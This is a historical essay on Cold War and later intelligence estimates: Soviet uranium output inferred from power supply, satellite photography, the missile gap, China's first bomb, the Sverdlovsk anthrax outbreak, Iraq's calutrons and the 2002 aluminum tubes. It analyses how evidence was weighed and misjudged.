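Ordinary consumption was hard to estimate because atomic plants were not the only large new users of power. The CIA's *Economic* report on postwar Soviet electricity lists aluminum, magnesium, nickel, copper and electric steel among the industries that had grown alongside atomic energy. The total could also be unreliable. In a later working paper, CIA analysts estimated new generating capacity largely from published plans and from what they thought particular local factories would need. Subtracting factories' needs from a total calculated partly from those needs is close to circular.

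Even a correct remainder would not show who was using the power. For the 1961 study, analysts searched satellite and aircraft photographs for new industry that might explain the large power supply south of Sverdlovsk. They found none in the areas free of cloud, but they saw two probable power lines disappear under clouds near the town of Arti, where they knew of no industry that would need them. Either a secret plant or an ordinary factory that nobody had noticed could explain such a gap. Reeves avoided much of this uncertainty by tracing power lines to particular sites.

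Estimating the Soviet stockpile still required the economists' work, because the stockpile depended on years of past production and Reeves's figure described the network only at about the time of the photograph. He dated the photograph to between mid-1957 and July 1958 from the number of generators at one station. He and the economists took another year to reconstruct the supply to the atomic sites from 1947 through 1957.

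### From megawatts to enriched uranium

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which account for how much uranium a plant processes and how far it separates the two isotopes. To estimate a plant's enriched uranium output from its power supply, an analyst needs to know how much electricity the plant uses per SWU and how many SWU it needs per kilogram of product.

World Nuclear University (2025), a training organization for the nuclear industry, gives the consumption of gaseous diffusion as up to 3,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU. For the second number, Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, estimates that 264 million SWU produced about 1,250 metric tons of 90 percent enriched uranium, or about 211 SWU per kilogram. A supply of 1,000 megawatts is a million kilowatts, and a year has 8,760 hours. If the plant ran all year and used all the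 power for enrichment, its output would be

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000\times 8{,}760}{3{,}000\times 211}\approx 13{,}800\text{ kilograms a year}$$

The 15 percent error in power puts this figure between 11.8 and 15.9 tons. But the efficiency of Soviet machines was far less certain than the power supply. Using Russian histories of the plants, Podvig estimates that Verkh Neyvinsk had a capacity of only about 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957. Dividing the corrected supply of 910 megawatts by that capacity gives about 8,900 kilowatt-hours per SWU, three times the figure used above. Some of the power may have gone to other uses, and Podvig's capacity is an estimate, but the plant was probably much less efficient than later diffusion plants. Modernization doubled its capacity by 1962, which would have reduced consumption to about 4,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU if the power supply had stayed the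 same.

The table shows the annual output in tons of 90 percent enriched uranium, using rounded efficiencies and the full range of Reeves's estimate:

| Electricity per SWU | 850 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,150 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 kWh | 11.8 | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| 4,500 kWh | 7.8 | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| 9,000 kWh | 3.9 | 4.6 | 5.3 |

The highest power figure is only 35 percent above the lowest, but the highest output is about four times the lowest. If each warhead takes 20 kilograms of uranium, the amount Podvig uses for illustration, 1,000 megawatts could mean enough for either about 230 or about 690 warheads a year. Observers of AI data centers have a similar problem when they convert power into computing capacity.

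A plant's output also depends on how much uranium-235 it leaves in its waste. By the standard formula for separative work, making a kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 227 SWU if the waste contains 0.2 percent uranium-235, but about 193 if it contains 0.3 percent. A planner with plenty of ore can therefore get about 18 percent more product from the same electricity by choosing the higher figure. Reeves could not have determined which figure the plant used from its transmission lines.

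American estimates of total Soviet production seem to have been better than the worst case in the table. NonPro Archive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) summarizes an intelligence estimate that the Soviets had produced the equivalent of 76 tons of weapons-grade uranium by mid-1961. Podvig's capacities for the three plants then operating imply roughly 60 tons, assuming steady growth between the dates he gives. The same estimate predicted 285 tons by mid-1966, while Podvig's capacities imply about 180.

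### When centrifuges replaced diffusion

Reeves's method worked because diffusion used so much electricity. But in 1957 the Soviets started a pilot plant at Verkh Neyvinsk with about 2,400 centrifuges. Podvig gives its capacity as 1,500 SWU a year, enough for about 7 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Its power use would have been too small to detect within the 150-megawatt margin of error for the whole site.

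Over the following decades, centrifuges replaced diffusion at all four Soviet enrichment plants. Bukharin (2004), in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, reports that electricity use fell about tenfold while capacity rose two to three times, so each SWU took a twentieth to a thirtieth as much electricity. The first full-scale centrifuge plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, which opened in stages between 1964 and 1966, raised the site's capacity by about 40 percent. If its machines were as efficient as the later ones, they would have raised the site's electricity use by about 2 percent.

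## Satellite photographs and the first Chinese atomic test, 1960–1964

In 1959 a single U-2 flight confirmed much of Reeves's work on the Urals power network. From 1960 American satellites could photograph far more of the Soviet Union and China than spy planes had. Analysts still had to work out what each building was for and whether it was in operation. In 1961 satellite photographs helped them cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missiles by about three-quarters, and the lower figure was much closer to the truth. In August 1964 similar photographs showed a nearly finished Chinese nuclear test site. Analysts predicted that China would probably not test a bomb that year, but it tested one within two months.

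### Knowing where to point the camera

The U-2's best photographs covered a strip only five miles wide, so planners needed to know roughly where a site was before they could photograph it. Lowenhaupt chose the atomic targets for a series of flights over Soviet central Asia and Siberia in August 1957. The Soviet Union had tested about twenty bombs near Semipalatinsk by then, but American analysts could not locate any of them to better than 30 miles. An Air Force specialist averaged the seismic locations of the five largest explosions for him. If the errors were independent, averaging would reduce an error of 30 miles to about 13, still too much for a five-mile strip. The plane flew directly over the proving ground anyway, four hours before a half-megaton test.

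Lowenhaupt also wanted pictures of a suspected atomic site near Tomsk, in Siberia. A German tailor who had been a prisoner of war there remembered some 12,000 convict laborers going to work in a fenced area in 1949, and his supervisor had told him it would be an atomic plant. In 1956 a CIA officer obtained a fur hat from another German who had lived in Tomsk. Laboratories found 50 parts per billion of uranium on the hat's surface. The uranium was slightly enriched in uranium-235, and they found no uranium-236, which forms in reactors and explosions, so it had probably come from an enrichment plant. Lowenhaupt aimed the flight at the tailor's fenced area, and the plane photographed an atomic complex covering about 40 square miles.

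The flights also revealed an unexpected town of 20,000 people on Lake Balkhash, which turned out to be the headquarters of an antimissile test range. But clouds hid a large atomic site near Krasnoyarsk, and analysts took another year to find a group of uranium mines in pictures they already had.

### Months of interpretation

Lowenhaupt had expected good photographs to show quickly how much electricity and cooling water a plant used, and so roughly how much it produced. But Soviet engineers had designed their own plants, and American analysts did not recognize much of the equipment. Richard Kroeck, a photo interpreter, spent five months on the Tomsk pictures. Analysts also could not tell from the pictures when each part of the complex had started working, and they needed those dates to estimate its total output. In 1958, a defector who had served there in a construction brigade supplied many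 of them.

That September, Soviet delegates at a conference in Geneva showed a film about a new atomic power station "somewhere in Siberia". Lowenhaupt, in *Somewhere in Siberia*, describes how analysts matched it to the Tomsk photographs and used the two together. The delegates said that the first reactor turned 22 percent of its heat into 100 megawatts of electricity. Lowenhaupt suspected that it was less efficient, because the 1957 photographs showed three cooling towers under construction for each reactor. He knew from Soviet technical publications that similar towers in Tomsk each got rid of at least 200 megawatts of heat. If the reactor needed all three, its efficiency was about

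$$\frac{100}{100+3\times 200}\approx 14\text{ percent}$$

At 22 percent, it would have had only about 355 megawatts of waste heat, and two towers would have been enough. American scientists who had seen the film reported between two and five towers. Lowenhaupt went to the last showing and counted four, one of which he took to be a spare.

The low efficiency suggested that the reactor's main purpose was to make plutonium. Analysts then used the aerial photographs to set the scale of the film's interior shots, and calculated that the fuel rods were about 8.5 inches apart, close to the roughly 8 inches they would have expected in a graphite reactor burning natural uranium, the type that had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. The result was convincing, but it depended on a film that the Soviet Union had chosen to show.

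### The first Corona satellites

U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended on 1 May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot one down. The CIA and the Air Force were already trying to launch Corona, a satellite that returned its photographic film to earth in a capsule. According to *CORONA*, a short history by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, twelve missions failed before the program recovered a test capsule with no film in it. On 19 August 1960, an aircraft near Hawaii recovered the first capsule with film by catching its parachute in midair.

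The mission photographed 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than all the U-2 flights together. The images had a ground resolution of about 40 feet, roughly the size of the smallest thing an interpreter could make out. This was much coarser than the U-2's resolution, but good enough to find 64 airfields and 26 new antiaircraft missile sites. Later cameras improved the resolution to about 10 feet by 1963 and 5 feet by 1967.

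Nobody could see the pictures until the capsule had landed and technicians had developed the film. President Eisenhower saw the first set six days after the capsule was recovered. Failed missions caused much longer delays. CIA (1995), a collection of documents on the program, reports that by August 1961 the agency had launched 17 camera satellites and recovered usable photographs from only four. Those four had covered nearly half of the area that interested American intelligence.

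### Correcting the missile estimate

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, in August 1957. In 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that it was mass-producing them. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a growing Soviet lead. American agencies had little evidence about how many missiles the Soviet Union had deployed, and their estimates differed widely. The estimates for 1960 in this table are from Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study of the episode:

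| Date of estimate | Source of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Army and Navy | about 50 |
| 1960 | Air Force | about 200 |
| June 1961 | agencies jointly | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | agencies jointly | 10–25 |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | about 50 |

The September figures come from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the declassified text of the new joint estimate. Even its range of figures may have been too high, since Bird and Bird write that the Soviets deployed their first ICBM at only one operational location. The missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and the Soviets were waiting for a smaller one.

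Interpreters could recognize launch sites because the sites closely resembled those at the Soviet test ranges, which the U-2 had already photographed. By September the analysts had found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two of them in unsuspected places, and had ruled out many suspected locations. But they had good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They put the top of their estimate at 25 launchers partly to allow for sites they had missed.

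Half coverage was enough to rule out a very large force. Suppose the Soviet Union had 200 launchers in groups of eight, the size the analysts assumed for new complexes. That would make 25 complexes. If each had an even chance of being in the area covered, independently of the others, the chance of finding five or fewer would be

$$\frac{1}{2^{25}}\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{25}{k}\approx 0.002$$

or about 1 in 500. But if there had been only 48 launchers, in six complexes, the chance of finding five or fewer would be 98 percent. The number of sites found was therefore strong evidence against the Air Force's old figure of 200, but said little about its new figure of 50. To reject 50, analysts had to rely on other evidence, such as the condition of the sites and the progress of missile tests.

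They also had a spy, the Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovskiy, who reported in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few working ICBMs. Bird and Bird credit both Penkovskiy and the satellites with settling the dispute.

### The closed cities

The Soviet Union built its main nuclear weapons plants in ten closed cities that did not appear on maps. Bukharin quotes a letter of November 1945 in which Kurchatov asked Beria to move the first plutonium plant to the shore of a lake, where lake water could cool it. At the original site, the plant would have needed cooling towers, whose steam would have revealed it, especially in winter. Someone had objected that enemy pilots could navigate by the lake, but Kurchatov replied that the area had many lakes of similar shape.

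Soviet authorities also banned flights over the plants, censored residents' letters and made departing construction soldiers sign 25-year secrecy agreements. These measures worked well against spies and travelers, but satellites could still photograph the plants. By 1965, according to Bukharin, American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet center that produced plutonium or enriched uranium. It had also found the weapons laboratory at Sarov and several factories that assembled warheads or made their parts.

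Some of the secrecy helped the searchers. By 1952, every administrative center in one area near Krasnoyarsk had disappeared from the annual Soviet list of such places. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues were already watching the area, and the missing names gave them another reason to watch it.

The Soviets had more success hiding weapons work that looked like ordinary work. Some research institutes and factories for non-nuclear warhead parts were in large cities such as Moscow and Novosibirsk. Bukharin found no clear sign that the CIA knew about them in the 1960s. The KGB, the Soviet security service, reported in 1967 that it was camouflaging nuclear weapons depots against satellites. It could not have hidden all of them, since American interpreters had reported on one near Berdichev, in Ukraine, in 1963.

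American analysts also had trouble judging what was happening inside buildings they could see. In 1964 they thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to be enriching much uranium with centrifuges, because its diffusion plants were so large. Centrifuges were already running at Verkh Neyvinsk, beside one of those diffusion plants. The analysts made a similar mistake about China that year.

### Waiting for a Chinese bomb

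China began its nuclear program in the 1950s with Soviet help, which the Soviet Union withdrew in 1960. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) traces the American forecasts that followed. In 1962 the agencies thought a test was possible in 1963 but more likely some years later. The Air Force, which had greatly overestimated Soviet missiles, dissented and correctly predicted a test in 1963 or 1964.

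In 1963 U-2 photographs showed what analysts identified as a small reactor at Baotou, in northern China. They estimated that it could provide enough plutonium for a test by early 1964. The Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963) adds that a normal number of difficulties would delay the test until late 1964 or 1965. That forecast was accurate on timing, but the analysts were wrong about which material the bomb would use.

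A year later, analysts had new satellite photographs of a remote site at Lop Nur in western China, taken between 6 and 9 August 1964. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), a special estimate dated 26 August, describes a 325-foot tower with part of a 19,600-foot-wide circle marked on the ground around it. Workers were building bunkers and instrument positions. The analysts were now convinced that this was a nuclear test site and thought it could be ready in about two months.

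The analysts doubted that China would have a bomb to put on the tower. The Baotou site was still under construction in September 1963, so they thought the reactor had probably started early in 1964, or late in 1963 at the earliest. They allowed at least 18 months from starting the reactor to having a bomb ready, which gave mid-1965 as the earliest date. They knew that China was building a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou, but believed it was incomplete. They concluded that, on balance, the test would come after the end of 1964.

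### Why the analysts discounted the test site

The estimate's mid-1965 date assumed that Baotou was China's only working source of bomb material. The analysts admitted that another reactor might exist, possibly in Sichuan, where they had not photographed some suitable areas. They had photographed about half of the places in China where geography would allow a reactor, and much of the area around nearly every place with other signs of atomic work. Because they had found no other working plant, they judged that one was unlikely to exist.

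A half-complete search had been informative about Soviet missiles because a large force would have had many sites. China needed only one more plant, and a search of half the country could easily miss it. If the search had an even chance of finding such a plant, finding nothing should have only halved the odds that it existed.

The preparations at Lop Nur, however, were evidence that China did have enough material for a bomb. The analysts themselves called it "incongruous" to get a test site ready without a bomb that was nearly ready too. If the site was four times as likely to be this far along with enough material as without it, and the search halved the odds that China had enough, the combined evidence would have doubled those odds. Even if the search would have found three hidden plants out of four, the odds would have stayed the same.

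The analysts explained the mismatch by arguing that Chinese weapons programs often progressed unevenly. Because the site was remote, Chinese leaders might also have started early to avoid a last-minute delay. This was reasonable, but one of the analysts' main examples of uneven progress was the supposedly unfinished plant at Lanzhou. They were using their belief that China had no enriched uranium to explain why it was preparing a test without any.

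The analysts had found the Lanzhou plant but did not realize that it was producing weapons-grade uranium. This was a different mistake from overlooking a hidden reactor, but in both cases they treated a lack of evidence for a working plant as evidence that there was none. The 1957 photographs of Tomsk could have made them more cautious. They showed four diffusion buildings operating beside a fifth still under construction, so a plant that looked unfinished from above could already be enriching uranium.

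### The last weeks before the test

On 11 September 1964 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American diplomat that China could test a bomb at almost any time. CIA analysts wrote in their daily bulletin that most of the evidence still pointed to a date after 1964, unless China had a reactor they had not discovered.

CIA director John McCone wanted a U-2 to photograph Lop Nur again. He noted in *Memorandum for the Record* (McCone, 1964) that Secretary of State Dean Rusk saw little use in knowing the exact date of a Chinese test, because Rusk could think of nothing he would do differently. Rusk also worried about the political damage from losing a plane. President Johnson approved a revised plan for the flight. On 29 September Rusk warned publicly that China might soon explode a bomb, so that a test would cause less alarm.

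The CIA's scientific intelligence office abandoned the August forecast on 15 October. Chamberlain (1964), in *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, told the agency's deputy director that the site was essentially ready and that a test "could occur at any time". Analysts had re-examined their pictures of Baotou and found that the power lines needed to run the reactor had been in place by March 1963. Eighteen months from that date would be September 1964. They therefore already had evidence for an earlier start when they wrote the August estimate. Chamberlain still thought that Lanzhou was only partly complete.

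China exploded the bomb the next day. In *Statement by the President on the First Chinese Nuclear Device* (1964), President Johnson said that the test "comes as no surprise". The remark was fair given Rusk's warning, but the agencies' last joint estimate had put the test in 1965 or later.

Chemists found from the fallout that the bomb had used uranium-235, which surprised almost everyone. The earlier nuclear powers had all started with plutonium, and the reactor identified at Baotou had encouraged American analysts to expect the same of China. According to a State Department report of 2 November, the analysts had felt strongly that China lacked the facilities to make weapons-grade uranium-235. They knew about Lanzhou but did not think it had been running long enough, and they found it hard to imagine the Soviet Union supplying the material. On 24 November the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded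 that the uranium had come from Lanzhou.

American officials had considered bombing China's nuclear plants before China could test a bomb. In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, advised against an unprovoked attack, partly because American intelligence was too poor to ensure that it would hit every important site. By then the Lanzhou plant had been making weapons-grade uranium for several months.

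## Soviet germ weapons and Iraqi uranium: programs missed and a program imagined

American analysts in 1964 had photographs of the Lanzhou plant and knew its purpose, though they misjudged whether it was working. They had far less evidence of the network of germ-weapon laboratories that the Soviet Union set up inside a supposedly civilian organization, and they did not learn its true size for about fifteen years. In Iraq before 1991, they missed a uranium project that employed thousands of people because it used a method they considered obsolete. In 2002 most American agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had revived its nuclear program, largely because it was trying to buy aluminum tubes.

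### A germ program with a civilian name

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or stockpiling biological weapons but allows research on defenses against them. At about the same time it began massively expanding its own weapons program, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). From the mid-1970s, Biopreparat, a huge organization that claimed to do civilian work, carried out part of the research. *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001), an obituary of the scientist who exposed Biopreparat, describes a network of secret laboratories that posed as a commercial enterprise and employed several thousand scientists and technicians.

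The uranium plant at Verkh Neyvinsk had used about 900 megawatts of electricity, but a laboratory that grows dangerous bacteria needs no unusual power supply, and most of its equipment would look normal in a vaccine factory. Koblentz (2009) cites the lack of easily detectable signatures as one reason germ programs are difficult intelligence targets. Biopreparat's cover made the visible signs even less informative. A large industrial country would have microbiology institutes whether or not it was making weapons, so the likelihood ratio for seeing one is close to 1.

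A military laboratory that worked on anthrax might have been legal, because the treaty allows defensive research. To prove a violation, outsiders had to learn what the work was for or how much material the laboratory kept, and overhead photographs could show neither. *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response*, a chapter of a 2005 report by a presidential commission on American intelligence, found that traditional intelligence collection still worked poorly or not at all against biological threats.

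### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals. People usually catch anthrax from infected animals or meat, but they can also catch it by breathing in spores. American intelligence had long suspected that the Soviets were researching germ weapons at Compound 19, a military site in the city.

No American sensor alerted analysts to the outbreak. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the first report of it to a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt in October 1979. That month the CIA noted an emigrant's story that 40 to 60 people had died, but judged the evidence too weak to blame a weapons accident. Early in 1980 the newspaper reported that an explosion at a military installation had released anthrax into the air. Analysts then searched satellite images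 and intercepts from the previous spring more carefully, and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and a visit to the city by the Soviet defense minister. The United States had held this evidence for months, as it had held the acoustic records of the first Soviet bomb before fallout prompted analysts to recheck them.

By March 1980 most agencies were convinced that the Soviets had an active germ-weapon program at Sverdlovsk. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* gave this a "high probability." The State Department agreed that the accident had involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence of current production. The committee cited official silence as one reason for its judgment, since Soviet authorities usually announced natural epidemics. The silence was evidence that they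 were hiding something embarrassing, but it ended on 24 March, when the Soviet news agency Tass described the outbreak as natural and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

The meat story was plausible. Anthrax was common in the region's livestock, and veterinarians had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine its evidence, and he was skeptical. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had seen nothing unusual.

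Much of the dispute came from a mistaken belief about timing. The deaths had continued for nearly two months, but analysts expected people who inhaled anthrax to fall ill within days. They supposed that airborne spores had killed the early victims and contaminated beef had killed the later ones. Meselson pointed out that nobody had evidence of intestinal anthrax, the form people get from eating infected meat. This made him doubt the CIA's sources, which were mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. Studies from the 1950s had shown that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms, but researchers rediscovered them only later. Given that longer delay, a single release into the air could explain all the deaths.

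The U.S. government had also damaged its credibility. In the 1980s it accused Soviet allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with a toxin called "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists investigated and found the charge unsubstantiated, which probably made him more doubtful of the government's claims about Sverdlovsk. In 1988 he called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and he defended it before a Senate committee the next year.

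Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak. In February 1992, as Russia's president, he told President George H. W. Bush that a military accident had caused it. Meselson's team visited the city that June and again in August 1993. They saw autopsy slides with the characteristic damage of inhaled anthrax and mapped where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reports that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat, spread by deliveries and shoppers, would have been very unlikely to produce that pattern.

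The map showed where the anthrax had come from but not how much had escaped. Meselson's team estimated a gram or less, an amount that defensive research might have involved. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to 10 kilograms, at least 10,000 times as much, which would have been hard to explain as anything but weapons work. The American case for a large release had rested partly on the number of deaths. By the autumn of 1980 estimates ranged from 200 to 2,000, and the Army reasoned in a 1981 memorandum that so many deaths would have taken tens of kilograms. The emigrant's original figure of 40 to 60 deaths was much closer to the truth.

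### What Vladimir Pasechnik revealed

Compound 19 belonged to the military, so even a correct account of the accident could not have exposed Biopreparat. In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the Soviet program was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. For most of the 1980s, the American government had publicly accused the Soviet Union of running a large program, but it had understated the program's size. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reports that some allies and independent experts had thought the American evidence on Sverdlovsk was thin.

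Pasechnik was only one source, and confirmation took time. In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published internal Soviet papers showing that officials were already arguing about how much to admit. In January the defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, had objected to exchanging any information with the Americans, because doing so would contradict the claim that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons. The day after the protest Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the defense industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a highly selective history of the program. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials lied to each other as well as to the world. A Western spy close to the leadership could therefore have heard denials that were sincere but false.

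British and American experts first visited the laboratories in January 1991 and left more suspicious. Another defector, Biopreparat's deputy director Ken Alibek, supplied further details in 1992. The Soviet Union had also set up a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to replace the production lost at Sverdlovsk after the accident there. American officials learned the plant's full extent only when a team visited it in 1995.

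### The calutrons nobody was looking for

Iraq's nuclear program was much easier to see. Davis and Kay, who both took part in the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that it had about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and a total value of $5 billion to $10 billion. Yet in November 1990 American agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb until the late 1990s, because they had not detected an organized weapons program (WMD Commission, *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 presidential report).

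Iraq turned to uranium enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. It tried several methods but relied mainly on calutrons, which the United States had given up soon after the Second World War. Iraqi engineers began with Manhattan Project data that had long been public. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes two assumptions that misled intelligence agencies: that no country would choose such an outdated method, and that satellites would quickly reveal anything that was so large and used so much power. Nobody was looking for calutrons, yet the failure to find any seemed to confirm that there were none.

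Experts had also judged calutrons by their wartime performance. Davis and Kay report that Iraqi engineers added modern electronic controls and designed the machines to run more than half the time. Outside estimates had not allowed for such gains.

The main plant, at Tarmiya on the Tigris north of Baghdad, had its own 175-megawatt substation. Thirty years earlier Reeves had estimated the Kyshtym reactor site's power supply at 150 megawatts, so Tarmiya's was large enough for an analyst to question. The central building measured about 80 by 120 meters, and 132 one-megawatt transformers stood beside it. During the Gulf War analysts identified the site as a possible centrifuge or missile factory. It lacked the air defenses and rows of fences they associated with important military plants, but inspectors later learned that the whole surrounding area was closed to civilians.

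Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been even closer to the program. They regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's declared nuclear research center, where engineers were building several generations of experimental calutrons. But they checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, not the rest of the site. The agency could demand special inspections but had never done so, and no government had asked for one in Iraq.

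Trade records were also ambiguous, since any research laboratory could buy the magnets, vacuum parts and electronics that a calutron needs. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities should have raised suspicion. The physicist Gsponer (2001) writes in *Iraq's calutrons* that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq intended to use calutrons. But he did not write a report on it until 1995, and Davis and Kay date the start of Iraq's calutron research to 1982, so his account is weak evidence that outsiders could have known.

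### What exposed the program

Early in the war, an American plane that had been diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building at Tarmiya. Reconnaissance pictures then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. This convinced the Americans that the site was important, and they destroyed it along with an identical plant at Ash Sharqat.

Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* recounts that in April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear material and let the IAEA inspect. Inspectors reached Tarmiya in May and ruled out centrifuges and missiles. The power supply and the layout of the rooms suggested calutrons. During their visit, an Iraqi defected and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project.

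Iraq's attempts to hide the equipment gave outsiders more to see. In May and June observers saw Iraqi crews repeatedly bury, dig up and move large round objects, possibly parts of magnets. On 23 June soldiers kept inspectors out of a barracks at Abu Ghraib. Time's *Disarmament* describes trucks, cranes and forklifts moving heavy, draped objects while the inspectors watched from outside. When the soldiers let them in three days later, the barracks was empty.

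On 28 June the team arrived without warning at a military transport compound at Fallujah. Guards again refused entry, but a few inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Others drove 30 kilometers around the compound and photographed the convoy, even though Iraqi security men shot at them. On 7 July Iraq admitted to its calutrons and other enrichment work but still denied that it wanted a bomb. In September inspectors found bomb-design calculations in Baghdad.

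Even with access to the site, inspectors could not be certain how close Iraq had been. Davis and Kay's article put it 18 to 30 months from having enough uranium for a bomb. A rough calculation from their figures gives a similar answer. Tarmiya was meant to hold 70 calutrons, which together would have produced 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. One machine would therefore have produced about 0.018 to 0.036 kilograms a month. Eight were running when the war began, and Iraq was adding about one a month. At the higher rate, the number of months T needed to produce 15 kilograms is given by

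$$0.036\left(8T+\frac{T^2}{2}\right)\approx 15$$

which makes T about 22 months. At the lower rate it is about 34.

But the machines had not reached their design performance. One ran at about two-thirds of the planned current and only 15 to 25 percent of the time, instead of 55 percent. If all of them had stayed at that level, they would have produced about a quarter of the design output, and the first 15 kilograms would have taken more than four years even at the higher rate. The agencies' forecast of a bomb in the late 1990s might then have been roughly right, although they were wrong about the program behind it.

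### A shipment of aluminum tubes

American agencies spent the 1990s watching for signs that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb, but could not say whether it had started. International inspections ended in 1998. At the end of 2000 the agencies still saw no sign of major steps toward rebuilding the program. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminum alloy, and they obtained samples after foreign authorities seized a shipment.

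The CIA thought that the tubes were for centrifuges, as rotors, the cylinders that spin the uranium gas. The Energy Department, which employed the government's main experts on enrichment, thought that Iraq wanted them for its Nasser 81, a small artillery rocket. The WMD Commission later reconstructed the main arguments:

| Feature | Case for centrifuges | Case for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Suitable for fast-spinning rotors | The Nasser 81 used it, and so did rockets made in 14 other countries |
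| Dimensions | Similar to two old centrifuge designs | The same as the Nasser 81's, including the thickness of the walls |
| Precision | Greater than rockets should need | Less than Iraq's earlier centrifuges needed |
| Price | Up to $17.50 a tube, which seemed high | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |

The size of the order also counted against centrifuges. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that Iraq could enrich uranium with rotors this narrow, but only inefficiently. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever operated so many. An army that fires rockets in salvos could easily use that number of tubes.

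All the agencies agreed that Iraq could use the tubes for centrifuges, and the CIA emphasized this agreement to policymakers, but it did not make centrifuges the more likely use. Suppose an analyst was 90 percent sure that the tubes were for centrifuges before learning that they matched the rocket. If a rocket builder would almost always order such tubes and a centrifuge builder would do so one time in 50, the odds for centrifuges fall from 9:1 to 9:50, a probability of about 15 percent.

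The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, could have supplied this information. Instead it judged that the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. The center's two main rocket analysts did not know the Nasser 81's dimensions, which the Energy Department had published within the government in August 2001. Early in September 2002, a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. In contrast, the analysts who studied Bitterfeld's calcium had surveyed the other possible customers before drawing their conclusion.

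Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, and the Army center called this "a poorly disguised cover story". The statement deserved little weight, because Iraqi officials might well have lied. But they would also have said it if it was true, so analysts had no reason to count it as evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges.

### The October 2002 estimate

In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate combining the agencies' views concluded with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and would probably have a weapon within the decade. Most agencies cited the tubes as "compelling evidence". The agencies responsible for intercepts and satellite images sided with the CIA on the tubes, although neither specialized in centrifuges or rockets. Their votes made the agreement look broader but added little independent evidence.

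Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the overall conclusion. The Energy Department disputed the tubes as evidence but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the program, a position it had already taken in *Iraq* (2002), its intelligence note of 13 September. The text of the estimate, reproduced in the Australian Parliament's *A Comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, mentions this agreement in the same paragraph as the case for the tubes, so a reader could easily have concluded that the dispute hardly mattered.

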